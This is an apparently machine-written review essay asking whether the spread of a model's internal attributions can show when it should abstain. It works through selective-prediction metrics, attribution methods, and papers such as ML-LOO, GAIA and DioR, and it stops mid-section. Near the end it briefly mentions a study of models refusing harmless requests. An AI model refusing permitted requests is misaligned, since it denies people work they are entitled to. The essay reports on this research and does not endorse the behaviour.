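# Can the spread of a model's internal attributions show when it should abstain?

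## What abstention is and how attribution spread is measured

Abstention means that a system declines to answer a particular input. If the system then passes the input to a person or another system, that is deferral. Both require some sign, when the system answers, that the answer is likely to be wrong. The usual signs come from the answer itself, such as the probability the model gave it. A less common proposal is to look inside the model at attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature, token (a word or piece of a word) or internal component contributed to an output. Whether attribution is spread over many parts or only a few would then be used to identify inputs on which the model should abstain or defer.

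In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested its advice on how urgently patients need care, using 60 cases written by clinicians. One case was a 36-year-old man with asthma who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. His oxygen saturation was 93–94%, and his blood carbon dioxide was slightly above normal, which in an asthma attack can mean that breathing is starting to fail. Three physicians had set the correct answer for each case, and for this man it was the emergency department. In 13 of 16 runs, ChatGPT Health recommended that he see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In its explanations, it described the carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but discounted it, partly because he was "still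 speaking in full sentences".

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that six other models, given the same case and prompt, sent the man to the emergency department in all 12 runs. A physician who audited the study disagreed with the "emergency" label for the asthma cases. The prompt also required one of four letters as an answer and forbade clarifying questions, so ChatGPT Health had no way to abstain. When models could answer in prose, 60% of the answers made urgent care conditional on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading. The man is still as good a candidate for deferral, because capable systems and physicians disagreed about him and waiting could have killed him.

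Would anything inside the model have shown that his case should go to a person? More generally, does attribution spread identify likely errors well enough to decide which inputs a person should handle, and does it do so better than alternatives that need less compute or are better tested?

### Selective prediction

Researchers study abstention under the name "selective prediction". Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces the idea to a 1957 paper by Chow; *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) points to Chow's 1970 paper, which derives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. With Chow's "reject option", a system can decline to answer for a penalty of d, between 0 and 1, while a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a right answer carries none. If the answer is right with probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the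 system should answer when 1 − p is at most d and decline otherwise. With d = 0.2, it should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right.

The trouble is that nobody knows p. In practice a system uses a score in its place. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard set-up: a predictor f produces an answer to input x, and a selector g compares an uncertainty score s(x) with a threshold τ. The system answers (g(x) = 1) if s(x) ≤ τ and abstains (g(x) = 0) if not. Two quantities then describe how it behaves:

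$$\text{coverage} = P(g(x)=1), \qquad \text{selective risk} = E[\,\ell(f(x),y) \mid g(x)=1\,]$$

Here y is the correct answer and ℓ is the loss, which is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and with this loss, selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. A system that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 8 of those 80 wrong has coverage of 0.80 and selective risk of 0.10.

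Coverage and selective risk have to be read together, because a system that answers one easy question and abstains on the other 99 has a selective risk of zero. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines the two in a single utility, in which a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t and an abstention scores 0. The average over all questions is coverage × (1 − selective risk − t). With coverage of 0.80, selective risk of 0.10 and t = 0.75, this is 0.80 × (0.90 − 0.75) = 0.12. Utility is positive only if more than a fraction t of the system's answers are right, which is Chow's rule with t = 1 − d.

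These figures are all calculated at a single threshold. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest gives the risk-coverage curve. A good score keeps the curve low, because the system answers the questions it gets right first and the ones it gets wrong last. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the area under the curve, where smaller is better, and the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. The risk at a fixed coverage is useful because a user runs the system at one point on the curve, while the area averages over all of them.

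*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two scores for Qwen-7B on a set of multiple-choice science questions, the average log-likelihood of the answer and a score from having the model check its own answer. At 80% coverage, self-checking cut the error rate from 0.369 to 0.271, a modest gain. For a user willing to accept 10% errors, the same change raised coverage from under 1% to 46% of questions. On TruthfulQA, the gain at 80% coverage was much smaller, from 0.444 to 0.395, and a plain sum of log-likelihoods did better still at 0.375.

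Some models learn during training when to abstain and have no adjustable threshold, so each gives a single point of risk and coverage, not a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) sets the rival method's threshold to match the trained model's coverage, then compares risk at that point. Comparisons that allow coverage to differ are hard to interpret.

### Ranking errors and calibration

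A score can fail by ranking the cases in the wrong order, or by ranking them correctly but assigning them the wrong numbers.

AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because reversing the score's sign turns an AUROC of 0.30 into 0.70. This matters for attribution spread because researchers disagree about whether diffuse or concentrated attribution suggests a likely error.

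FPR@95 also measures how well a score ranks errors above correct answers, but at one demanding threshold, the one that catches 95% of the errors. It is the share of correct answers flagged at that threshold. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a score has an FPR@95 of 0.40, the system flags 95 errors and 360 of the 900 correct answers. A reviewer then reads 455 answers to find 95 errors, and the 545 unreviewed answers contain the other 5.

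Two scores can have the same AUROC and very different FPR@95. A score that ranks 90% of the errors above every correct case and the other 10% below every correct case has an AUROC of 0.90, but catching 95% of the errors requires flagging every correct case, so its FPR@95 is 1. A score that ranks every error above 90% of the correct cases and below the other 10% also has an AUROC of 0.90, but its FPR@95 is 0.10. In a hospital this difference would matter a great deal, because the errors the first score misses are the ones that look safest.

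A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain because it is the same for every answer. Confidence can also be badly calibrated and still rank answers perfectly, as when a model gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one.

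Repairing calibration therefore need not improve abstention. The common repairs are monotone, meaning they stretch or squeeze the confidence scale without changing the order of the cases. Rabanser compares a model's actual curve with the curve that a perfect ordering would give, and splits the gap into five sources: irreducible noise in the data, the limits of the model, errors in ranking, statistical noise, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Monotone calibration cannot reduce the ranking errors, because that requires a score that reorders the cases.

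Attribution spread is initially uncalibrated, so an entropy of 0.51 is not a probability. Using it to decide when to abstain requires a threshold chosen from labelled cases, and conformal methods choose one with a stated error guarantee. But the threshold only divides an existing ranking of cases in two.

### How attribution works

The most direct way to find out what a token contributed is to take it away. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define influence in just these terms: a token matters if removing it would substantially change what the model generates. Leave-one-out attribution runs the model once on the full input and records the probability p of the output. It then removes or masks token i, runs the model again, records the new probability p₋ᵢ, and takes the drop:

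$$A_i = p - p_{-i}$$

For a response of many tokens, a ratio of probabilities is often more convenient than a difference. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) use the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability with a prompt token present and its probability with that token unknown. For the unknown case, they average over every token that could appear in that position, weighting each by its probability given the rest of the prompt. This avoids deleting the token and giving the model an incomplete sentence.

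The choice between a difference and a log ratio changes the spread. Suppose the output has probability 0.90, removing one token lowers it to 0.45, and removing another token instead lowers it to 0.09. The two tokens hold 36% and 64% of the total attribution when it is measured by differences, but 23% and 77% when it is measured by log ratios. The log ratio therefore gives a more concentrated attribution for the same model and input.

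Leave-one-out can also underrate information that appears more than once. If a patient's message mentions breathlessness twice, removing just one mention may change nothing, so both score close to zero even though the answer depended on breathlessness. The method is also slow because it needs a separate run for every token.

Integrated gradients avoids the separate removals. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. Used alone it can mislead, because a network's output often flattens out: once the evidence is overwhelming, a little more or less makes no difference, and the gradient is near zero for exactly the features that settled the matter. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a baseline input x′, meant to stand for "no information", moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

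$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The method has a property called completeness, which means the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline. In a language model, x is made up of embeddings, one list of numbers for each token, so researchers sum the attributions within each token to get one score for it. According to Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, the method takes roughly 50 to 300 passes through the model.

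Choosing the baseline is difficult. The same notes list zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as candidates, and warn that the choice can change the scores dramatically. It can also change their spread. For example, let f(x) = x₁ + x₂ and let the input be (3, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are 3 and 1, so the first feature holds three quarters of the total. With a baseline of (2, 0), the attributions are 1 and 1, so the spread is even. Completeness holds in both cases, with sums of 4 and 2, so it doesn't determine which baseline to use.

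Attention weights require no extra computation, because the model already produces them. A transformer, the design behind current language models, contains many attention heads, and each head assigns every token it can read a weight for how much it draws on that token. The weights of one head are positive and sum to one, as attribution shares would, but they are an unreliable measure of attribution because information from different tokens mixes from layer to layer. By the upper layers, the position of "asthma" also holds information from much of the rest of the message. Shilpika and colleagues recount the dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions. In 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights often correlate weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can yield similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention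 counts as an explanation depends on what one expects an explanation to provide.

Attention heads also differ in which words they weight. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model answering a question about the length of a player's field goals. One head puts high weight on the three distances in the text, while two others put it on seemingly unrelated words. Averaging over heads makes the useful one harder to detect. They instead learn a coefficient for each head from a set of real token removals. The weighted attention then predicts the effect of removing tokens about as well as methods that carry out many removals for each new case. An entropy computed from raw averaged attention may therefore reflect the averaging more than how the model uses the text.

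All of these methods score the input. An attribution graph instead maps which internal components influenced which others in producing one output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the internal components active on that input, and the output, and each connection has a number for how much one node contributed directly to another. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) uses a simpler, related method. It measures the gap between the model's strongest tendency to begin an answer and its strongest tendency to begin an abstention, in logits (the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities). This gap is a sum of contributions from separate parts of the network, and the paper looks for the subset of attention heads and feed-forward layers that causes it. The result is a list of scored components. A graph also includes the connections between them, so attribution spread can be measured over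 components or over the paths that join them, and the two measurements can differ.

### Measuring the spread

Once there is a list of attributions a₁, …, aₙ, something has to turn it into one number. Four measures are in common use.

The standard deviation is the typical distance of the attributions from their mean: the square root of the average squared difference. The interquartile range is the distance between the value a quarter of the way up the sorted list and the value three quarters of the way up. For normalised entropy, one first turns the attributions into shares pᵢ that sum to one, and then computes

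$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

where a share of zero adds nothing. H is 0 when one part holds everything and 1 when all parts hold the same. The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares.

Two inputs with four features each might have attributions of (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). For the first input, the entropy terms are about 0.179, 0.230, 0.150 and 0.150, which sum to 0.71. Dividing by ln 4, or 1.386, gives a normalized entropy of 0.51. The squared distances from the mean of 0.25 sum to 0.405. Dividing by 4 gives 0.101, and the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.32.

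| Measure | (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | A higher value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.32 | 0 | more concentrated |
| Normalised entropy | 0.51 | 1 | more diffuse |
| Top-1 share | 0.80 | 0.25 | more concentrated |

Standard deviation and entropy are both called "dispersion", but they rank these two inputs in opposite orders. Standard deviation measures how far the values lie from one another, so it is zero when they are equal, while entropy measures how evenly the total is shared, so it is highest when they are equal. A result about "dispersion" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the formula. Under the rule "abstain when dispersion is high", standard deviation would send the uneven case to a person, and entropy would send the even one.

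The interquartile range has a different weakness, in that it can miss a single dominant token. Showing this takes a longer list, because with four values the result depends on the convention for quartiles (0.225 by one, 0.40 by another). Suppose one of twenty tokens has an attribution of 0.81 and the other nineteen have 0.01 each. The values at the quarter and three-quarter marks are both 0.01, so the interquartile range is zero. It is also zero when all twenty tokens have 0.05. Normalised entropy separates the two lists, at 0.35 for the first and 1 for the second.

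The other measures vary with prompt length. If one token holds all the attribution, the standard deviation of the shares is 0.43 in a four-token prompt and 0.10 in a hundred-token prompt, though both are as concentrated as they can be. Normalised entropy is correctly 0 in both cases, but it varies with length when several tokens share the attribution. Four tokens with equal shares score 1 if they are the whole prompt and 0.30 if 96 irrelevant tokens surround them. A detector built on either measure may partly be measuring prompt length.

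Integrated gradients and leave-one-out can both give negative attributions to parts of the input that counted against the output. Entropy can't be computed from negative shares, because a negative number has no real logarithm, and different ways of removing the minus signs give different results. For attributions of 0.9, −0.8, 0.1 and 0, normalised entropy is 0.63 with absolute values and 0.23 with the negative value set to zero. Absolute values seem better for detecting doubt because they include strong evidence against an answer, but they cannot distinguish two features that conflict from two that agree.

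Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, used absolute attribution values on the same set of triage cases that includes the man with asthma. In small open models, whose internals they could read, they scored how much each internal feature contributed directly to the choice of letter. In both Gemma models they tested, over 91% of the unsigned attribution fell on features that respond most to the multiple-choice instructions. The medical features they had identified contributed nothing at that point. Yet the information was in the model. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, could tell from the case text whether emergency care was among the right answers, with an AUROC of 0.95 or more. Measures of spread would not show this because they use only the sizes of the attributions, not which features they fall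 on. For example, 90% on "four puffs without relief" gives the same entropy as 90% on "reply with one letter".

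## The case for a score based on attribution spread

A model can be confident for bad reasons. If someone puts a specially designed banana sticker in a photograph of a sailing boat, an image classifier may label the whole photograph "banana" with a probability close to 1. That probability doesn't reveal the problem because it is only the final output of the calculation. Supporters of attribution-based scores argue that attributions retain some information about how the model reached its answer, so they might reveal faulty processing even when the answer looks fine.

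*On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2023) illustrates the idea for language models with two trivia questions. Falcon-40B, an open model, correctly placed the resort town of Sliema on Malta, and its attributions were concentrated on "town" and "island". When asked which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297, the model answered Robert the Bruce instead of William Wallace, and its attributions were spread over the whole question. Snyder and colleagues hypothesised that attribution entropy would be high when a model makes something up.

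The first example is less reassuring than it looks, because the attribution fell mainly on two generic words. Many resort towns are on Mediterranean islands, so the answer depends on the word "Sliema". Entropy is low whether the attribution is concentrated on "Sliema" or on the generic words.

Attribution spread can help with abstention only if answers with the same output probability sometimes have different attribution patterns, and those differences correlate with whether the answer is right. Cases like the banana sticker make the first condition plausible. The second needs a test on a model's ordinary mistakes, but the early research, on image classifiers between 2019 and 2023, mostly tested whether a detector could spot images that an attacker had altered or images of a kind the model had never seen.

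### Using attribution to choose what to test

In *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Jha, Raj and colleagues proposed a confidence score that needs only the trained network. The usual way to correct a network's confidence is to fit an adjustment on held-out labelled data, which users of a finished model may not have for privacy or security reasons. Their method instead makes small changes to the image and checks whether the classification stays the same. An image has thousands of pixels, so there are far too many possible changes to try, and most alter pixels that don't matter to the classification. The method therefore uses attributions to choose which pixels to change.

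The algorithm has four steps:

1. Record the network's classification and compute an attribution Aⱼ for each feature xⱼ.
2. Give each feature a probability in proportion to the size of its attribution divided by its value:

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}$$

3. Make many copies of the image, resetting features to a baseline (black, in the simplest case) with these probabilities.
4. Run the network on the copies. The confidence score is the share of copies whose classification has not changed.

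Jha and colleagues divide each feature's attribution by its value, xⱼ, to estimate how sensitive the output is to that feature. With a baseline of zero, an integrated-gradients attribution is the feature's value times its average gradient, so the division leaves the average gradient. Their proof drops a term containing the second derivative. One of the conference's reviewers, whose comments are in NeurIPS's *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), found this suspicious because integrated gradients can give a high score to a feature whose gradient at the input is zero, so a high ratio need not mean high sensitivity. The same reviewer thought the method made sense without the theorem. This seems right, because the method only requires that features with low attribution rarely change the classification.

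The reviewer also raised a second problem with a zero baseline. A black pixel already equals its baseline, so its attribution is zero and the ratio is zero divided by zero. For white digits on a black background, the method can therefore test the effect of removing part of a digit but not of adding a stroke.

This score uses attribution without measuring its spread. Take the attributions (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05) from the previous section. Suppose that each feature has the value 1, the leading class's score is the sum of the attributions, and each copy resets one feature. Resetting the first feature lowers the leading score from 1.00 to 0.20. If the runner-up class has a fixed score of 0.10, the leading class stays ahead in every copy, so the confidence is 1. If the runner-up has a fixed score of 0.50, resetting the first feature changes the classification. This happens in 80% of the copies,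 so the confidence is 0.20. Normalised entropy is 0.51 in both cases because the attributions are the same.

Spread does matter when the margin is thin. With even attributions of 0.25 each and a runner-up at 0.50, no single reset changes the classification, so the confidence is 1. Concentrated attribution therefore tends to lower this score. Jha and colleagues remark that wrong decisions on altered or unfamiliar images "often hinge on a relatively small concentrated set" of features. Snyder and colleagues expected the opposite from language models.

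The best-known result uses a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Jha and colleagues gave it pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and letters (notMNIST). The network can only output digits, so all its answers for these pictures were wrong. The score was above 0.85 for 70% of the digits, 19% of the clothing and 26% of the letters.

The difference is real, but it would make a poor rule for abstention. A system that answered only above 0.85 would still name a digit for about a fifth of the clothing and a quarter of the letters, and would abstain on 30% of the digits. Networks usually classify about 99% of MNIST digits correctly, so nearly all of those abstentions would be unnecessary. A different threshold would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

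Other experiments gave similar results. The score fell along with accuracy as digits were rotated further, up to 50 degrees. It was also low for most of 1,000 photographs with banana, toaster or baseball stickers. Of the attribution methods, DeepSHAP, which averages over several baselines, separated digits from the other pictures slightly better than integrated gradients, and plain gradients did worst.

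None of this measures how well the score ranks a network's ordinary errors. The reviewer asked for such a measure, either an AUROC for misclassified images or the gain in accuracy from abstaining on the least confident ones, but the published paper has neither. It does compare the score with a calibrated one on rotated digits, by plotting the two distributions. After seeing the authors' response, the reviewer was still not convinced that the method beat Platt scaling, a standard correction fitted on held-out data, and noted that most people who train networks have such data. Another NeurIPS reviewer doubted the premise that attributions are concentrated, at least for ImageNet photographs, where integrated gradients did not look sparse.

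### Thresholding the spread itself

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the proposal by setting a threshold on a measure of spread. It aimed to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies them. The paper computed leave-one-out scores for the pixels by setting them to zero. The scores varied visibly more for the altered image than for its original, though the two images look identical to a person.

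They tried three measures of this variation: the standard deviation, the interquartile range, and the median distance of the scores from their median. All three separated altered from natural images. They chose the interquartile range, which was slightly better and is robust to extreme values, and flagged images where it was high.

The interquartile range may not measure spread in the sense that matters here, because the leave-one-out scores are raw drops in probability rather than shares that sum to one. If every score in an image becomes 50 times larger, so does the interquartile range, but the shares and the attribution entropy don't change. The paper's abstract describes the detector as "thresholding a scale estimate" of the attribution scores. The detector may mainly measure how much the output changes when pixels are removed, rather than how the attribution is divided among them.

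A typical attack looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, so it leaves the image just past the boundary between two classes, where many pixels can shift the probabilities. Yang and colleagues conjecture that adversarial images lie in such an unstable region. But the output probability is also low near a boundary, so a plain threshold on it might catch many of the same images. Yang and colleagues mainly compare their method with three detectors that use a network's hidden layers, and those comparisons don't show whether attributions add any information beyond the output.

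The method's main failure makes this worse, because it misses confident errors, which attribution was supposed to reveal. An attacker can push an image further past the boundary, until the network gives the wrong class a probability close to 1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the interquartile range then has the same weakness as earlier detectors, which work only near the boundary. The leave-one-out formula suggests why. When the probability is 0.9999, removing any one pixel hardly changes it, so all the scores and their interquartile range are close to zero. A detector that works only on uncertain predictions adds little to the model's own probability.

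To fix this, they looked earlier in the network. They reasoned that a slightly altered image starts out close to its original and drifts away layer by layer, so the middle layers should still contain signs of uncertainty even when the output has none. For units in those layers, they computed leave-one-out scores, which measure how much a unit's activation changes when a pixel is removed, and then calculated the dispersion of each unit's scores. A logistic regression, fitted on 1,000 altered images and their 1,000 originals, combined these dispersions into one score. This takes no extra runs of the network, because each run already computes the middle layers.

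The repaired detector did very well against known attacks. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its AUROC was between 0.981 and 0.999 across six attacks. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of natural images, it caught between 46% and 96% of the altered ones, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the AUROC was still at least 0.964 for the same type of network, but the share caught at that threshold fell as low as 33%. (The results for a second network on CIFAR-100 are identical for two different sets of three attacks, which looks like a copying error, so they are best ignored.)

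Attacks of mixed confidence were harder to detect. When Yang and colleagues varied how far one attack pushed the images past the boundary, the detector's AUROC was 0.840, far above the other detectors' 0.620 to 0.649. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of natural images, it caught only 42% of the altered ones. Trained on this mixture, the detector now did worse on low-confidence attacks, with an AUROC of 0.711, than on high-confidence ones, with 0.988.

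The main experiment gives limited evidence about abstention because it included only successful attacks and correct answers, with no ordinary mistakes. The altered images were all made from test images that the network had classified correctly, and those originals were the comparison group. A message from a patient with asthma is not an attack, so there is no particular reason to expect a tampering detector to flag it.

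The other limit, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is the amount of computation required. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, and each value needs its own run. They suggest scoring a random sample of pixels instead. A prompt of a few hundred tokens would need fewer runs, though each run of a large language model takes much more computation.

### Unfamiliar images and dense gradients

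An input can also be unlike anything the model has seen. *GAIA* (2023) builds on the observation that attribution maps look sensible for familiar images and messy for unfamiliar ones. For a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the map highlights the object if it belongs to one of those categories, but is often meaningless for a plant or animal outside them. The paper turns this difference into two scores, both computed from the gradients of the output with respect to the network's internal feature maps, which are filtered versions of the image arranged in channels.

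The simpler score, GAIA-Z, is the share of nonzero gradients in each channel. Many gradients are zero on familiar images, so most of a feature map has no influence on the predicted label, but far fewer are zero on unfamiliar images. The paper uses a Taylor expansion to connect this to attribution. If an output's gradient with respect to a feature is zero throughout, every term containing that feature vanishes, so the feature's attribution must be zero. When most gradients are nonzero, many features receive some attribution.

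This is a crude measure of diffuseness because it counts how many parts have any influence and ignores how much influence each has. For four attributions, it would score (1, 0, 0, 0) at 0.25. It would score both (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05) and an even split at 1, although their normalised entropies are 0.51 and 1.

GAIA-A uses averages instead of counts. It divides the size of the average gradient in each channel by the square root of the average gradient at the network's last feature layer, because the two averages behave in opposite ways on familiar and unfamiliar images. It also adds up the gradients for all the labels, not just the predicted one. Both versions then combine the channels by squaring their values, adding them and taking the square root. A high score marks the image as unfamiliar.

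*GAIA* reports a figure called FPR95, which differs from the FPR@95 defined earlier. It is the share of unfamiliar images that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. The averages over several sets of unfamiliar images are as follows:

| Training data and network | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 3.26% | 12.73% | 26.36% (ASH) |
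| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40 | 17.96% | 18.78% | 37.09% (ODIN) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 29.10% | 68.97% | 74.51% (ReAct) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet40 | 38.63% | 36.29% | 66.13% (KNN) |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 52.92% | 37.42% | 32.18% (ASH) |

The abstract's large gains of 23.10% and 45.41% are correct if read as percentage points, for the first and third rows. On ImageNet, which is closer to realistic use, GAIA-A was behind two rivals, ASH and Rankfeat (36.80%), and its reported 17.28-point improvement there is over another gradient-based method. *GAIA* argues that ASH needs careful tuning while GAIA has no parameters to adjust. That is mostly fair, but someone still has to choose the layers. The ImageNet figures use only the last of four blocks, and with all four blocks, GAIA-A's rate rises to 42.38% and GAIA-Z's to 63.28%.

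The averages also hide some failures. With WideResNet40 trained on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z let through 15% of house-number images but 87% of images from TinyImageNet, a set of small everyday photographs. Eight of the nine rival methods did better on TinyImageNet. With the ImageNet network, it let through 11% of texture images and 71% of photographs of places.

One of the paper's own checks tests the argument from bad reasons. When GAIA-A used only the label the network had predicted, and left out the division, it let through 71% of unfamiliar images on ImageNet instead of 37%, no better than the best score computed from the output alone. Much of the method's strength on ImageNet therefore comes from gradients for all the labels and from how the two averages are combined, rather than from the reasons for the network's answer.

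This case is hard to extend to language models. *GAIA* reports poorer performance on vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, and reports that existing attribution methods are rarely used on vision transformers. GAIA-Z also depends on gradients that are exactly zero, which are common in networks whose units switch off completely but rare in networks with the smoother units that most language models use.

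### Attribution entropy in a language model

Researchers have used attribution entropy itself with language models, for a purpose close to abstention. Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model documents to consult before or while it answers, and dynamic versions try to retrieve only when the model needs help. The usual trigger is a token with low probability. In *DioR*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object that low probability shows that the model is unsure of a token, but not that the statement is false. They wanted a warning before the first word, because by the time such a token appears, the model may already have written something wrong.

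DioR has two detectors. One checks the text for made-up content as the model writes it. The other, called Early Detection, runs beforehand and uses attribution. It works in this order:

1. Integrated gradients gives each token of the question an attribution.
2. The attribution entropy is computed from these scores.
3. A small recurrent network, a type of classifier suited to sequences, predicts whether the model will get the answer wrong.
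4. If so, the system searches for documents before LLaMA2-7B answers. Tokens with above-average attribution become candidate search terms.

To train the classifier, Guo and colleagues had LLaMA2-7B answer questions drawn from Wikipedia, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. This produced 5,201 examples, of which they used four fifths for training.

The entropy formula in the main text has a sign error. It reads

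$$\text{IG}(Q) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{-IG_j}{\sum_k IG_k}\,\log\!\left(\frac{\sum_k IG_k}{IG_j}\right)$$

In the printed formula, the fraction inside the logarithm is one over the token's share, so its logarithm is positive and the extra minus sign makes the total the negative of entropy. Four equal attributions give −1.39 and (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05) gives −0.71, so the more concentrated pattern gets the higher value. The appendix has the correct definition. The sign hardly matters for a trained classifier, which learns from the examples which direction predicts errors. But a fixed rule such as "retrieve when entropy is high" would retrieve for the wrong questions if it used the printed formula.

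The paper is also unclear about the classifier's inputs and about when retrieval should happen. In the main text, the classifier's only input is the attribution entropy. In the training algorithm, the inputs are the question, the model's answer, the reference answer and the attributions. Neither answer is available when Early Detection is supposed to run, and a classifier that sees both during training could learn to compare them. The main text defines the classifier's output as the model's confidence, yet says that an output of 1 triggers retrieval. In the appendix's pseudocode, retrieval happens when confidence is absent.

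As a whole, DioR improves on earlier systems. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, it gave exactly the reference answer 27.4% of the time, against 26.1% for the next best system and 18.4% with no retrieval. The question here is how much of that comes from attribution entropy. The nearest thing to an answer is an experiment in which Guo and colleagues removed Early Detection entirely:

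| Test set | Full DioR | Without Early Detection | Without the detector that runs during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA (exact match) | 0.266 | 0.258 | 0.239 |
| HotpotQA (exact match) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.223 |
| IIRC (exact match) | 0.201 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| StrategyQA (precision) | 0.659 | 0.652 | 0.646 |

Each set has about 1,000 questions, so Early Detection adds seven to ten right answers per set. A difference that small could well be chance on any one set, though the model got more answers right with the module on all four. The module may also save work, since the model generated text 3.04 times per HotpotQA question with it and 3.57 times without it.

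Even if the gain is real, it is the effect of the whole module, which includes the classifier, the early search and the choice of search terms. Isolating the entropy's contribution would require replacing only the entropy, for example with the probability of the first token or with a random trigger. Guo and colleagues report no such test. They give an AUROC of 0.79 for the detector that runs during writing but none for Early Detection. Their evidence for Early Detection is one illustrated pair of questions and a set of plots, and they describe the difference in attribution entropy between right and wrong answers as "subtle".

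Earlier results suggest that any signal in the attribution spread will be subtle. The idea and much of the design come from Snyder and colleagues, who had already trained a recurrent classifier on integrated-gradients attributions, with six models and four sets of questions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.34 to 0.68, and reached 0.60 in only three of the 24 combinations of model and question set. The values well below 0.5 are odd, because a classifier that has learned the direction from labelled examples should not reverse it on a random sample of the same questions. They may reflect unstable training.

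The choice of token may partly explain why the attributions performed poorly. Snyder and colleagues attributed the first token of each response, and 96% of responses began with a line break. The attributions therefore mostly explained why the model started a new line, not why it gave an answer such as Robert the Bruce. The choice of token can't be the whole explanation, though, because other internal signals read at the same position did better.

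Detection mistakes also matter less in DioR than in a system that defers. A false alarm from Early Detection only triggers a document search, and the second detector may still catch an error that the first one misses. When a triage system defers, a false alarm takes up a clinician's time, and there may be no later check to catch a missed error. A trigger accurate enough for retrieval could therefore be much too inaccurate for deferral.

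No paper found from 2025 or 2026 uses attribution entropy to decide when a model should abstain or pass a case to a person. The most closely related papers from 2026 measure other things. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of models that turn down harmless requests, reverses the order of the calculation. It takes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, replaces one prompt token at a time with a neutral value, and records how much the entropy changes. This shows which words make the model unsure, but it doesn't measure how evenly the attribution for an answer is spread across them.

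Recent work on abstention uses simpler signals. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) trains models to abstain when a problem lacks necessary facts, and examines the result with next-token entropy. On a geometry question with missing conditions, the trained model was most uncertain at the words about what was missing, and it abstained, while the original model filled the gap with an assumption. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* uses the model's final hidden state to compute a gap between answering and abstaining, based on a list of 17 tokens that clearly begin an abstention. Other researchers give a classifier the whole attribution graph instead of a measure of its spread.

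## The case for detectors trained on a model's internal computation

Attribution entropy reduces a model's computation to one number. If one kind of error concentrates attribution while another spreads it out, a single entropy threshold can't detect both. Some researchers therefore train a classifier on many measurements of the computation, using answers labelled right or wrong.

A trained classifier needs more labelled data than a fixed rule, because it learns entirely from labelled cases, while the rule needs them only to set its threshold. The classifier will also use whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training data, which may be faulty reasoning but may also be the question's length or topic.

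### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

The most thorough attempt comes from Meta. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, judge single steps of a model's written reasoning, such as "14 + 7 = 21". Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, has four stages:

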